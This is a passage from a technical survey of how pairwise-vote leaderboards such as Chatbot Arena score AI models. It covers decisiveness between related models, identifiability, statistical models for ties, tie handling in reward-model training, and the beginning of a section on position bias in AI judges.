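Economists have an exact logistic version, the nested logit, which sorts options into groups called nests. Options in the same nest share part of their noise, and a number λ between 0 and 1 sets how much. If the menu contains just two options from one nest, the nested logit gives

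P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)/λ))

This is the decisiveness formula with k = 1/λ. The noise in the difference has λ² times its usual variance, so the correlation within the nest is 1 − λ² and k = 1/√(1 − ρ), as in the normal case with ρ₀ = 0. Nests can also contain smaller nests, with versions grouped by generation and generations grouped by lab. The model then requires k to be at least as large for two versions from the same generation as for two from different generations of the same lab.

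Both of these are cases of a broader model, in which the win rate depends on the score gap divided by a distance between the two options. He and Natenzon prove that win rates fit this model exactly when they satisfy moderate transitivity, which requires that if A beats B and B beats C, A's win rate against C exceeds the smaller of those two win rates, unless all three are equal. This condition lies between strong and weak transitivity. The row of the earlier table in which A beats C 65% of the time satisfies it. Similarity can therefore break strong transitivity without creating a cycle, and strong transitivity is the condition that guarantees Bradley–Terry gets the order right.

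### The size of the effect on Arena

Bakshi and colleagues tested the idea on the 2024 log of 1.8 million votes on 129 models. Before using any votes, they labeled every pair of models from public names and documentation. A version pair is two releases of one model, such as GPT-4 from March and June 2023. A size pair is two sizes of model from one generation, such as Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. A same-lab pair is two models from different generations by one developer. All other pairs count as unrelated and have k = 1.

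They then fitted the scores and the three multipliers together, excluding ties and pairs with fewer than 50 decisive votes. This left 1.14 million votes on 2,650 pairs. The table gives the multipliers with 95% intervals for this fit and for the same fit on the 2025 release.

| Relation | Pairs, 2024 | k, 2024 | k, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions | 17 | 1.37 (1.20 to 1.76) | 1.23 (0.97 to 2.37) |
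| Sizes | 49 | 1.26 (1.14 to 1.34) | 1.21 (1.01 to 1.45) |
| Same lab | 119 | 1.12 (1.01 to 1.19) | 1.16 (1.00 to 1.34) |

The 2024 intervals come from resampling whole families of models, because there are few families and one unusual family could otherwise make the result look too certain. Leaving out any single family kept the version multiplier between 1.34 and 1.43. Twice the gain in log-likelihood over Bradley–Terry was 177.6 for three extra parameters, or 104 after correcting for excess scatter in the votes, compared with about 3 expected by chance.

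Llama 3 is the clearest case. The 70B model beat the 8B model in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, whereas their results against other models imply 60.3%. This difference of 4.4 percentage points is about eight times the standard error of the observed rate. In Elo points, the head-to-head gap is 105 and the implied gap is 73.

The multipliers do not depend on fitting everything at once. The previous section compared direct log-odds with those implied by shared opponents, using separate votes for each. The slope was 0.99 for unrelated pairs, 1.28 for versions, 1.23 for sizes and 1.10 for same-lab pairs. Related models tend to have close scores, but this does not explain their higher slopes, since unrelated pairs with the same spread of score gaps have slopes of 0.98 to 1.00.

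The 2025 release covers 53 newer models and has about a thirteenth as many votes as the earlier release. Its multipliers alone are barely distinguishable from 1. A joint test of all three, which also included pairs with 30 to 49 votes, rejects Bradley–Terry (p = 0.004, or 0.008 after the correction for scatter). Pooling the two releases gives multipliers of 1.35, 1.25 and 1.12, and all three intervals exclude 1.

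Arena also does not pair models at random. Bakshi and colleagues therefore looked at MultiPref, which pairs six models in every combination about equally often. Its multipliers were 1.47 for size pairs and 1.11 for same-lab pairs, but the dataset has only one size pair, and both intervals include 1.

### Ties, timing and prompts

The multipliers stayed above 1 in every check on the 2024 log, though some checks moved them a good deal.

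| Check | Versions | Sizes | Same lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main fit, without ties | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| Ties as a third outcome, all ties | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Ties as a third outcome, plain ties only | 1.43 | 1.26 | 1.14 |
| Ties as half wins | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| Pairs with at least 200 votes | 1.44 | 1.26 | 1.13 |
| English prompts | 1.33 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| Coding prompts | 1.32 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
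| Other prompts | 1.35 | 1.29 | 1.12 |
| Without each model's first four weeks | 1.64 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Without doubtful family labels | 1.44 | 1.27 | 1.12 |

Related models tie more often than unrelated ones. Ties make up 44% of votes between versions of the same model and 43% between sizes, compared with 35% between unrelated models. Counting a tie as half a win moves every win rate towards 50%, and the shift is larger for pairs that tie more. A model that wins 65% of decisive votes has a win rate of 59.8% if 35% of all votes are ties, and 58.4% if 44% are. This counting rule therefore explains some of the fall to 1.19.

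A model that treats ties as a third outcome avoids this problem, and the size and same-lab effects hardly change under it. The version effect is less certain, at 1.21 if "both are bad" votes count as ties and 1.43 if only plain ties do.

Timing probably does not explain the version effect. Arena shows a new model often in its first weeks, frequently against its predecessor, so changes in models or voters could have produced the effect. But the effect grew when Bakshi and colleagues left those weeks out. They also found a multiplier of 0.99 for 387 pairs of unrelated models that had joined the site within two weeks of each other.

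The mix of prompts is harder to rule out as a cause. The size multiplier was 1.09 on the hardest prompts and 1.51 on the easiest. Because related models also tend to do well and badly on the same topics, Bakshi and colleagues sorted the prompts of the 2025 release into 20 topics and gave each model a separate score for each topic. The multipliers rose to 1.46, 1.20 and 1.24. Topics this broad contain very different prompts, so differences between prompts could still be part of the cause.

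### Wording and formatting matter more than meaning

Voters don't know which models they are comparing, so a family relationship should affect votes mainly through the answers. Two of Arena's releases include the text, which let Bakshi and colleagues replace the family labels with direct measures of how alike the answers are:

- Wording is the overlap in words, with rare words counting for more.
- Formatting is similarity in length and in the number of headings, bullet points, code blocks and the like.
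- Meaning is the similarity of two embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent what a text is about.

The table shows twice the gain in log-likelihood over plain Bradley–Terry for each measure. The family labels use three parameters, and each of the other measures uses one.

| Added to Bradley–Terry | 2024 text release | 2025 text release |
|---|---|---|
| Family labels | 15.5 | 13.3 |
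| Wording | 9.6 | 66.9 |
| Formatting | 14.1 | 38.1 |
| Meaning of the answer's opening | 2.2 | 26.8 |
| Family labels, with wording already included | 7.9 | 0.8 |

In both releases, similarity in meaning predicts decisiveness less well than similarity in wording or formatting, and embeddings of whole answers did no better than embeddings of their openings. In the 2025 data, each standard deviation of similarity in wording multiplies decisiveness by 1.12. Versions of one model are 2.4 to 3.0 standard deviations more similar in wording than the average pair, so their multiplier is 1.3 to 1.4. The same calculation gives about 1.2 for different sizes of one model and 1.1 for models from the same lab. These multipliers are close to those estimated from the family labels in the 2024 data.

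The two releases differ on whether text similarity accounts for the whole effect. Once the model includes wording, the labels add almost nothing in the 2025 data but still add something in the 2024 data. Bakshi and colleagues drew 50 subsets of the 2025 data, each the size of the smaller 2024 data, and the labels never added as much as they had in 2024, so the difference in sample size does not explain the result.

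These are associations, and shared lineage causes similar wording. Pairs that receive many coding prompts also give more similar answers because of the prompts.

### Limited attention as a rival account

Xing has a different explanation for why some pairs are more decisive than others, which is that voters do not study every comparison equally well. In Xing's model,

ln [ P(i beats j) / P(j beats i) ] = ηᵢⱼ + βᵢⱼ (Rᵢ − Rⱼ)

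Here Rᵢ is how good a voter would judge answer i to be after careful study. The multiplier βᵢⱼ is never negative and measures how strongly the difference between Rᵢ and Rⱼ affects the vote. The term ηᵢⱼ is a bias towards one answer for reasons unrelated to quality, such as its position on the screen.

The economic theory of rational inattention motivates the formula. In this theory, people weigh the benefit of a better choice against the effort of gathering information. If κ is the effort needed per unit of information, then β is 1/κ. When β is the same for every pair and there is no extra pull, Bradley–Terry holds exactly, because β only rescales the scores.

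In this model, a vote share near 50% may mean that the two answers are equally good, or that one is much better but few voters notice, for example because the worse answer has a subtle error in fluent text. The ranking can also change when some differences in quality are easier to notice than others. In one of Xing's examples, voters notice the gap between the second- and third-best answers far more easily than the other gaps, and Bradley–Terry ranks the second-best answer first, as it did with the 300 votes in the first section.

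β does the same work as k, but attention suggests the opposite result for near-copies. If similar answers are hard to tell apart, their β should be low and their votes close to even. Bakshi and colleagues point out that the votes show the reverse.

Xing's formula leaves β free for every pair, so this counts only against a particular assumption about attention. Near-copies may be easy to compare, as the similar rectangles were. If so, β is high and the two accounts agree. Voters who can't find a difference between near-copies may also press the tie button, which leaves the decisive votes to people who did find one. That would fit the higher tie rate between relatives and could explain part of their decisiveness.

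Xing's test of Bradley–Terry on Arena votes was inconclusive. From a release of 57,477 battles, Xing dropped ties and model pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. Xing then split the squared log-odds into a part that one score per model could produce and a remainder, the cyclic energy. The remainder was 4.2% of the total. In simulated votes that obeyed Bradley–Terry, it averaged 2.5% and reached 4.2% in fewer than 1 in 100 simulations (p < 0.01). When ties counted as half wins, the p-value rose to 0.06.

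The similarity effect produces cyclic energy too, without any cycle. Take two relatives A and B and an unrelated model C. The log-odds around the loop add up to

k(s_A − s_B) + (s_B − s_C) + (s_C − s_A) = (k − 1)(s_A − s_B)

This total is zero only if k is 1 or the related models have equal scores. For the two Llama 3 models, it is about 0.19. The loops with the largest totals in Xing's data also involve close model versions, including two releases of GPT-4. Xing attaches no significance to this because no single loop can be distinguished from chance.

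The misfit from using one score per model is small. Xing estimates it at 0.0013 bits (0.9 millinats) per vote after a rough correction for noise. Near even odds, this corresponds to a typical error of about 2 percentage points in the win rate, which agrees with the excess scatter that Bakshi and colleagues found in the larger log.

### What win rates cannot identify

Xing proves that win rates alone can't separate quality from attention and the extra pull. For any set of scores, some choice of β and η reproduces the votes exactly. More votes of the same kind would not help, so the missing information has to come from something other than the vote.

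Response times may help measure how much two options differ. Xing analyzed an existing experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters knew the true difference in every trial. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. An extra second of looking at one bar was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, although people may also look longer at what they are about to choose.

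When votes split evenly, slow responses might therefore mean that the pair is close, while fast responses might mean that voters overlooked a difference. Nobody has shown that this works for chatbot answers, where response time also depends on the length of the text.

Correlated noise also creates an identification problem. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove that with three or more items, infinitely many combinations of scores and correlations produce the same pairwise win rates. This is because n items have n − 2 more unknown scores and correlations than win rates, even after the overall level and scale are fixed.

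Suppose A beats B 69% of the time, B beats C 69% and A beats C 84%. These rates fit a probit model in which both neighboring gaps are 0.5 and the noise in every comparison has a standard deviation of 1. They fit equally well if the gap from A to B is 0.4 and the gap from B to C is 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.8 for A against B, 1.2 for B against C and 1 for A against C. A and B are near-copies only in the second version. Because both versions predict the same win rates, collecting more two-way votes can't determine which is right.

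Bakshi and colleagues avoid this problem by giving every pair with the same relation the same multiplier, so they estimate three numbers instead of thousands. The relation labels come from outside the votes. However, this method shows only how correlated the noise is between related models compared with unrelated ones. If unrelated models have uncorrelated noise, the 2024 multipliers imply correlations of 0.47 for versions, 0.37 for sizes and 0.20 for same-lab pairs. If unrelated models have a correlation of 0.3, which is plausible when they share training data, the figures become 0.63, 0.56 and 0.44.

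### Three answers at a time

Three-way votes can reveal correlated noise between similar models that pairwise win rates can't. Suppose models A, B and C each beat one another half the time. With uncorrelated noise and equal spread, each would win a third of three-way votes. If A and B are near-copies, their noise is highly correlated and C wins close to half.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that three-way choices determine all the scores and correlations, apart from the overall level and scale. For n items and an error of ε, the number of three-way rankings their method needs grows roughly as n²/ε², and they show that no method could use far fewer.

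They also tested this in a simulation where all items had equal scores but strongly correlated appeal, using a person's ranking of four items to predict the same person's choice between two others. A probit model fitted to pairs was right about 50% of the time, and one fitted to three-way choices was right 79% of the time. On real ratings of films, jokes and sushi, three-way fits beat pairwise fits by up to about 5 percentage points but hardly improved on the logit model, which ignores correlations. The estimated correlations looked sensible. For example, the two *Kill Bill* films in the Netflix data had a correlation of 0.57.

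Arena never shows three answers at once, so Bakshi and colleagues ran a three-answer test with AI judges. Eight inexpensive models answered 200 English prompts from Arena. Four judges from different labs then picked the best of two or three answers without being told which models wrote them, making 138,400 judgments in total.

Each test had a pair of related models, S₁ and S₂, and an unrelated model T. Bakshi and colleagues measured the odds of T over S₁ when the third answer came from S₂, and again when it came from an unrelated model about as strong as S₂. Under Luce's axiom, the odds should be the same in both cases. If S₂ takes votes mainly from its near-copy S₁, the odds of T over S₁ should be higher when the third answer comes from S₂.

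The log-odds were 0.10 higher on average (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16). With three equally strong answers, perfect copies would raise them by 0.69. In the nested logit, the increase for equally strong answers is (1 − λ) × 0.69, so an increase of 0.10 corresponds to a λ of about 0.86 and a k of 1.17, which is within the range of the Arena multipliers.

However, that figure pools choices across prompts. When Bakshi and colleagues compared odds within each prompt, the average shift fell to 0.03 (−0.03 to 0.09). The shift stayed at 0.12 for GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 5.5 showed no clear shift.

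Pooling votes across prompts can create the effect even if the votes on each prompt satisfy Luce's axiom. Suppose S₁ and S₂ are both good at coding and bad at poetry. Adding S₂ then takes votes from S₁ on the coding prompts, where S₁ would have won most of its votes, and changes little on the poetry prompts, where T wins anyway. In the judges' two-answer choices, related models did tend to succeed on the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.35 between versions of the same model, compared with 0.09 between unrelated models.

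The nested logit does not fit two-answer and three-answer choices together either. For three of the four judges, nests fitted to two-answer choices predicted three-answer choices worse than a model without nests.

The PRISM dataset shows correlation in human judgments more directly, because 1,396 people rated two to four answers on the same screen. After removing each model's average rating, Bakshi and colleagues found that ratings had a correlation of 0.50 between versions of a model, 0.27 between sizes and 0.33 between models from the same lab, compared with 0.14 between unrelated models. By the formula for k, these correlations imply multipliers of 1.31 for versions, 1.08 for sizes and 1.13 for models from the same lab. PRISM has only two version pairs, and in people's actual choices only one of them, Claude 2.0 and 2.1, clearly took votes from each other.

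The evidence therefore suggests that votes between near-copies are more decisive, but it doesn't show why. Individual voters may compare near-copies only on their differences. Or near-copies may appeal to the same people or do well on the same prompts, so that the correlation appears only when votes are pooled. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) found that differences in people's tastes alone could explain similar patterns in choices of snacks and images. Arena's users almost never judge the same prompt twice, so the site's votes can't show which explanation is right.

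### Correcting the scores

Bakshi and colleagues used the family labels to build a correction with six extra parameters, a decisiveness multiplier and a tie multiplier for each relation. The correction lowered log loss on held-out votes from the 2024 log by 0.96 millinats per vote overall, and by 6.6 on votes between related models. The tie multipliers alone account for 0.91 of the overall 0.96.

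The decisiveness multipliers improve predictions of which model wins. On held-out votes, plain Bradley–Terry puts the log-odds between related models about 9% too close to even, and the multipliers reduce this error to 4%. They lowered log loss on decisive votes between related models by only 0.29 millinats, with a similar gain on pairs missing from the training data and no detectable gain on later votes. Even the right multiplier k would lower log loss by only about (k − 1)²g²/8 nats per vote, where g is the score gap in log-odds. For related models g is typically 0.5, so correcting a 10% error lowers log loss by 0.3 millinats and moves the predicted win rate by about one percentage point.

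It is unclear whether multipliers learned on old models work for new ones. Bakshi and colleagues specified a test before running it. They learned the correction from the 2024 log, froze it, fitted scores for the 2025 models using only votes between unrelated models, and then predicted the votes between relatives. The correction improved log loss by 0.14 millinats, with an interval from −2.92 to 1.68. The frozen multipliers tended to overcorrect. A single multiplier of about 1.1 for all relatives would have fitted the 2025 votes best, but its interval includes 1 when they resample whole labs. A correction based on the similarity of the answers did somewhat better, reducing the typical error in win rates between relatives from 3.1 to 2.8 points, though its gain in log loss is also uncertain.

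A developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the old one can avoid the problem by collecting direct votes between the two. Bakshi and colleagues simulated this choice, assuming their 2024 multipliers are correct. With 1,000 votes against unrelated opponents, Bradley–Terry's estimate of the win rate between the versions was typically off by 3.0 percentage points, and adding more of these votes never reduced the error below about 2.5 points. About 260 direct votes gave the same 3.0-point error, and 1,000 direct votes reduced it to 1.5 points.

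## Ties

The Bradley–Terry formula assigns no probability to votes without a winner, but more than a third of the votes in Arena's public log have no winner. Analysts drop these votes, split them between the two AI models, or add a third outcome to the formula. For a typical pair, this choice can change the fitted gap from 76 to 120 Elo points. The competing statistical models predict nearly the same results, so most of that difference is a change of units.

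### How often voters name no winner

Chen and colleagues report that 18.7% of votes in the log ending in August 2024 are ties and 17.0% are "both are bad" votes. Counting both kinds of vote as ties gives a tie share of 35.7%. Discarding the "both are bad" votes gives 22.5%, because the number of ties stays the same while the total shrinks.

*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that roughly 30–40% of battles were draws in three other releases, which cover 106,000 battles between text models, 24,000 between search agents and 30,000 between models that read images. Shares that high probably combine votes from the two buttons.

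Combining plain ties with "both are bad" votes hides how differently they change over time. Chen and colleagues followed pairs of models whose versions never changed and found that the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of plain ties stayed flat. In 14 pairs that were often compared in both 2023 and 2024, the "both are bad" share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Across the whole site it barely moved, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024, because better models kept replacing older ones.

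### Counting a tie as half a win

The usual shortcut adds half a win to each side for every tie. Chiang and colleagues did this for Arena's early leaderboard, and Chen and colleagues do it for both buttons. In the likelihood, a tie then contributes

½ ln P(i beats j) + ½ ln P(j beats i)

If a tie counts as half a win for each side, its likelihood is largest when the two win probabilities are equal, so every tie pulls the two scores together. The fitted "win probability" then becomes an expected result, the chance of a win plus half the chance of a tie, and the product rule has to hold for the odds of that expected result.

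*Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025) argues that two draws should count the same as one win and one loss. A player with one win and four draws should therefore get the same strength as one with three wins and two losses, because both scored three points out of five.

The argument works if a tie is evidence that the two sides are equal. If instead a fixed share t of prompts can't separate any two models, and the other votes follow Bradley–Terry, ties act like the random clicks in the earlier lapse-rate formula, with t as the lapse rate. At t = 35.7%, a true gap of 100 Elo points looks like 63, and a true gap of 400 looks like 203. Because the two gaps shrink by different proportions, no single rescaling can recover both.

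A change in the share of ties can also move the scores even when voters' choices between the models stay the same. Within the same pairs of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 percentage points over the 2024 part of the log. When voters picked a winner, they kept choosing the stronger model about 66.5% of the time. If the share of votes without a winner rose from 30% to 44%, counting each of those votes as half a win for each model would shrink the stronger model's lead from 82 to 65 Elo points.

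### Two models with a third outcome

In 1967 Rao and Kupper gave ties a probability of their own by adding a threshold. Suppose a voter perceives the difference between two answers as sᵢ − sⱼ plus logistic noise. Under Bradley–Terry, model i wins whenever the perceived difference is above zero. Under Rao–Kupper it must be above η, model j wins if it is below −η, and anything in between is a tie:

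P(i wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ − η)))

P(j wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sⱼ − sᵢ − η)))

P(tie) = 1 − P(i wins) − P(j wins)

With ν = exp(η), two equal models tie with probability (ν − 1)/(ν + 1). Setting η to zero gives back Bradley–Terry.

Davidson took a different route in 1970, starting from Luce's choice axiom. The axiom requires the odds of a win against a loss to be exp(sᵢ) to exp(sⱼ), whether or not a tie is on offer. Davidson therefore kept those two weights and gave the tie a third:

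- i wins: exp(sᵢ)
- j wins: exp(sⱼ)
- tie: δ · exp((sᵢ + sⱼ)/2)

In Davidson's model, the probability of a win, loss or tie is that outcome's weight divided by the sum of all three weights. The tie's weight is δ times the geometric mean of the two strengths, so equally strong models tie with probability δ/(2 + δ). *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) points out that Rao–Kupper does not satisfy Luce's axiom, because its threshold changes the ratio of wins to losses.

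Davidson's model also partly justifies counting a tie as half a win. The logarithm of the tie's weight is ln δ + ½sᵢ + ½sⱼ, so a tie enters the likelihood as half a win for each side. Given the schedule of battles, the fit depends only on each model's wins plus half its ties, and on the total number of ties. These totals are not enough to fit the Rao–Kupper model.

The fitted gaps still depend on how many ties there were, which *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* calls a flaw. Take two players who meet five times, with the first scoring three points:

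| Wins, losses, ties | Gap with half wins | Gap under Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 0 | 70 | 70 |
| 2, 1, 2 | 70 | 120 |
| 1, 0, 4 | 70 | No upper limit |

With only two players, Davidson's model estimates the gap in strength from the ratio of wins to losses alone, so ties don't affect it. Ignoring ties makes sense if they carry no information about relative strength, but not if they are evidence that the players are equal.

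### One pair under each model

In an example of 1,000 votes with proportions close to Arena's averages, A wins 430, B wins 215, and 355 have no winner. Of those 355, 185 are plain ties and 170 are votes for "both are bad."

Under Davidson's model, the ratio of A's strength to B's is 430/215 = 2, a gap of 120 Elo points. The tie parameter δ is 355 / √(430 × 215) = 1.17.

Under Rao–Kupper, the log-odds that A wins, rather than loses or ties, are (s_A − s_B) − η, which here equals ln(430/570) = −0.282. For B they are −(s_A − s_B) − η, which equals ln(215/785) = −1.295. Half the difference between these values gives a score gap, s_A − s_B, of 0.507, or 88 Elo points. Half their sum, with the sign reversed, gives a threshold η of 0.788, so ν = e^η = 2.2.

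| Treatment of the 355 votes | Gap between A and B (Elo points) |
|---|---|
| All count as half wins | 76 |
| Plain ties count as half wins, "both are bad" dropped | 92 |
| All are ties under Rao–Kupper | 88 |
| All are ties under Davidson | 120 |
| All dropped | 120 |

Rao–Kupper and Davidson both fit the 1,000 votes exactly, so these votes cannot show which fits better. Their predictions differ for a third model, C, that trails B by as much as B trails A. Rao–Kupper predicts that A beats C 55.6% of the time, ties 30.2% and loses 14.2%. Davidson predicts 54.5%, 31.8% and 13.6%. If each tie counts as half a win, A's expected score against C is 70.7% under Rao–Kupper, 70.4% under Davidson and 70.6% under Bradley–Terry fitted with half wins. Even if the parameters were known exactly, the difference in tie rates would reach two standard errors only after about 3,400 votes between A and C.

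A gap of 88 points under one model can describe the same behavior as a gap of 120 points under another. The models share the assumption that a single parameter describes every pair's tendency to tie, and this assumption matters more than the choice of formula.

### One tie parameter for 129 models

Siavash Ameli and colleagues tested that assumption in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*. They fitted 30 configurations of Bradley–Terry, Rao–Kupper and Davidson to 1.37 million comparisons among 129 chatbots. The configurations with one tie parameter had errors above 10% on ties.

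A separate threshold for each of the 8,256 possible pairs would invite overfitting, so Ameli and colleagues build the thresholds from parts that belong to single models:

ηᵢⱼ = gᵢ · φⱼ + gⱼ · φᵢ

Here gᵢ is a short list of numbers fitted for model i, φᵢ is a list of the same length fixed in advance from cosine functions, and the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results. The length of the lists controls how flexible the thresholds are. The formula uses a sum because in a product, one model with a low value would lower the threshold of every pair it belongs to.

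The framework also allows correlated noise, as in the earlier account of near-copies, but estimates the correlations from the votes instead of from family labels. To limit the number of parameters, it gives each model its own noise variance plus a few noise factors shared with other models.

The factored thresholds cut the errors on ties by a factor of about 100. Log loss fell much less, from 1.0095 nats per vote for plain Rao–Kupper, with 130 parameters, to 1.0044 for a version with 3,225 parameters. Both figures come from the votes used for fitting, where extra parameters always help.

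Akaike's criterion, a standard correction for this, subtracts one nat per parameter over the whole dataset. The larger model gains about 7,000 nats in total and loses about 3,100 for its extra parameters, which leaves an expected improvement of 2.8 millinats per new vote instead of 5.1. Even 2.8 may be too high, because the criterion assumes independent votes. The stricter Bayesian information criterion subtracts about 7 nats per parameter at this sample size, so the plain model would score better under it.

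Some of the 2.8-millinat improvement carries over to new votes. Bakshi and colleagues gained 0.91 millinats on held-out votes with three tie multipliers. That is about a third of the improvement with a tiny fraction of the parameters, though the two analyses prepared their votes differently. Ties evidently vary between pairs in a stable way, and part of the pattern is simple enough for three multipliers to capture.

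### What voters mean by a tie

Counting a tie as half a win for each model treats it as evidence that the two models are equally good. Tang, Zhang and colleagues suspected that ties often reflect the prompt more than how the models compare, since two models of very different quality can both answer an easy question correctly.

They first ran four rating systems (Elo, Glicko-2, TrueSkill and a running version of Bradley–Terry) through the three releases in time order. Each system predicted a win, loss or draw before every battle and then updated its ratings. They repeated the runs without updating ratings after draws, but still scored the predictions for those battles.

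Skipping those updates raised accuracy by a relative 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley–Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. For search agents, Bradley–Terry's accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Deleting the same number of updates at random made no difference, so the benefit doesn't come from using less data.

The gain suggests that a draw gives these systems little information about which model is stronger, but it doesn't show that the answers were unequal. Two answers can be equally good on one prompt even when one model is better overall, and a rating updated after every battle will then shift because of noise. A batch fit averages out much of this noise. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.999 between batch ratings with and without ties.

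Tang, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 of the prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely as normal on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The most subjective prompts produced more wins and losses. At the other ratings, the draw rate did not differ significantly from normal, so easy prompts don't explain why draws are also common on the rest.

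The two models' ratings, by contrast, barely predicted draws. Draws were noticeably rarer only in the tenth of battles with the widest rating gaps, at 0.89 to 0.96 times the usual rate. Tang, Zhang and colleagues take this as further support for their view, but the classical formulas predict much the same. Under a threshold model, the draw rate should change little with the rating gap when most opponents are close in rating. With the δ from the worked pair, Davidson's formula predicts that models 100 Elo points apart tie 97% as often as equal models, and models 200 points apart 90% as often.

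Ties may also reflect indifference, and the higher tie rate between related models supports this. Low effort is harder to assess. Someone who presses "tie" without reading would do so for any prompt or pair, which would add a constant share of ties. Much of the observed share is constant, but a wide threshold would also produce a constant share. The public log records when each vote was cast but not how long the voter spent reading, so it isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

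### "Both are bad" as a verdict on quality

Rao and Kupper's threshold applies to the difference between two answers. The "both are bad" button seems to depend on their level. Chen and colleagues describe it with a separate rule: a voter presses it when even the better answer falls below the standard r that the voter expects,

max(qᵢ, qⱼ) < r

where q is the quality the voter perceives. Their data fit this reading. The share of such votes was 20.4% in the weakest third of model pairs and 14.5% in the strongest third. It was also lower on easy English prompts (14.7%) than overall (17.1%).

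The stronger model's share of decisive votes had no trend in 2024. Careless voting would have pushed that share towards 50%, so it would not explain the rise over time. The rise also appeared among returning voters. For the same pair of models, people whose votes spanned at least a month became 1.90 percentage points more likely each month to reject both answers.

Neither classical model lets the probability of a tie depend on how strong the two items are overall, because raising both scores by the same amount leaves every probability unchanged. Chess also has such a dependence, but in the other direction, since draws become more common as both players get stronger. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) presents a model that allows for it.

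For Arena, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, proposed a "grounded" Rao–Kupper model with four outcomes. It adds an imaginary bad model whose score is fixed at zero. With φ = exp(score) for each real model and a tie parameter λ of at least 1,

P(A wins) = φ_A / (φ_A + λφ_B + 1)

P(B wins) = φ_B / (φ_B + λφ_A + 1)

P(both are bad) = 1 / (1 + φ_A + φ_B)

and plain ties take the remainder. Suppose φ_A = 3, φ_B = 2 and λ = 1.5. A then wins 42.9% of votes and B 26.7%, 16.7% say both are bad, and 13.8% are ties. Doubling both strengths lowers "both are bad" to 9.1% and hardly changes the ratio of A's wins to B's.

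Frick and colleagues trained language models to read a prompt and output all these parameters for it, so the tendency to tie can vary by prompt. This fits the evidence on easy questions better than a single λ for the whole site does.

Grounded scores are meant to measure absolute quality because their zero point is fixed, but that point depends on what voters consider bad, which changed over time. In the 14 pairs where "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, the formula would lower both models' scores by about 88 Elo points, although neither model had changed, and leave the gap between them the same. Grounded scores from different months are therefore comparable only if the fit corrects for the change in standards. Chen and colleagues show that such a correction can work: subtracting the monthly drift seen in other models' pairs reduced the average trend in "both are bad" votes from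 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month.

### Ties in reward-model training

Many reward-model datasets offer no tie button, so annotators have to pick a winner even when they see no difference. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, assume that annotators follow Rao–Kupper and choose at random whenever they would have declared a tie. On average this is the same as counting half wins. If the true score gap is g, a Bradley–Terry reward model then learns

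g + ln[ (2ν + (1 + ν²)e⁻ᵍ) / (1 + ν² + 2νe⁻ᵍ) ]

The second term always shrinks the gap. In the worked pair, it reduces Rao–Kupper's 88 Elo points to the 76 obtained by counting ties as half wins. For small gaps, the proportion lost is the square of the tie rate between equal answers, so a tie rate of 37.5% reduces the gap by 14%.

A uniform loss of 14% would only rescale the rewards. But if the tie rate depends on the prompt, the same difference in quality produces a smaller reward gap on prompts where annotators find it hard to choose. The reward model understates a small quality gap by 4% where equal answers tie 20% of the time, and by 36% where they tie 60% of the time.

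Liu and colleagues tested a correction on Anthropic's HH dataset using direct preference optimization, which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The correction solves the formula above for the true gap during training. With ν = 5, it raised a 160-million-parameter model's accuracy on held-out preferences from 53.3% to 60.4%. Answers from a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with the correction beat those from the ordinary version in 55.8% of decided comparisons judged by Llama 3 70B and 53.7% of those judged by Qwen2 72B.

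The improvement may not come from a better account of ties. Liu and colleagues chose a ν of 5 because it gave the best accuracy, rather than to match a measured tie rate. That value implies that equally good answers tie 67% of the time. In addition, the smaller model did barely better than chance with ordinary training.

They then asked the same two AI models to mark the ties in HH. Of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama marked 847 (0.5%) and Qwen 3,553 (2.2%), both far below the share of ties on Arena. Because so few ties would hardly affect training, Liu and colleagues built smaller training sets with a larger proportion of them. The chatbot trained with Rao–Kupper did better against the ordinary one as that proportion rose, and it had a clear advantage when every pair was a tie. In that case the ordinary method can learn only from the annotators' forced choices between near-equal answers.

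Liu and colleagues had no human-labeled ties. Arena's 2025 release of full conversations would allow the same comparison on human-labeled ties.

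## The effect of which answer is shown first

AI judges often change their verdict when two answers swap positions. Some favor the first answer and others the second, and the direction can depend on the task. People seem to have a weaker position bias, though few studies have measured it well. If both orders are shown equally often, a constant position effect narrows the gaps between estimated scores but keeps the ranking. If they aren't, it can change the ranking too.

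### The order term

The usual extension of Bradley–Terry adds one number, δ, for the advantage of being first. (Davidson's tie parameter uses the same letter but is unrelated.)

ln [ P(first answer wins) / P(second answer wins) ] = s(first) − s(second) + δ

A negative δ favors the second answer. With δ = 0.4, the first of two equally good answers wins 59.9% of the time.

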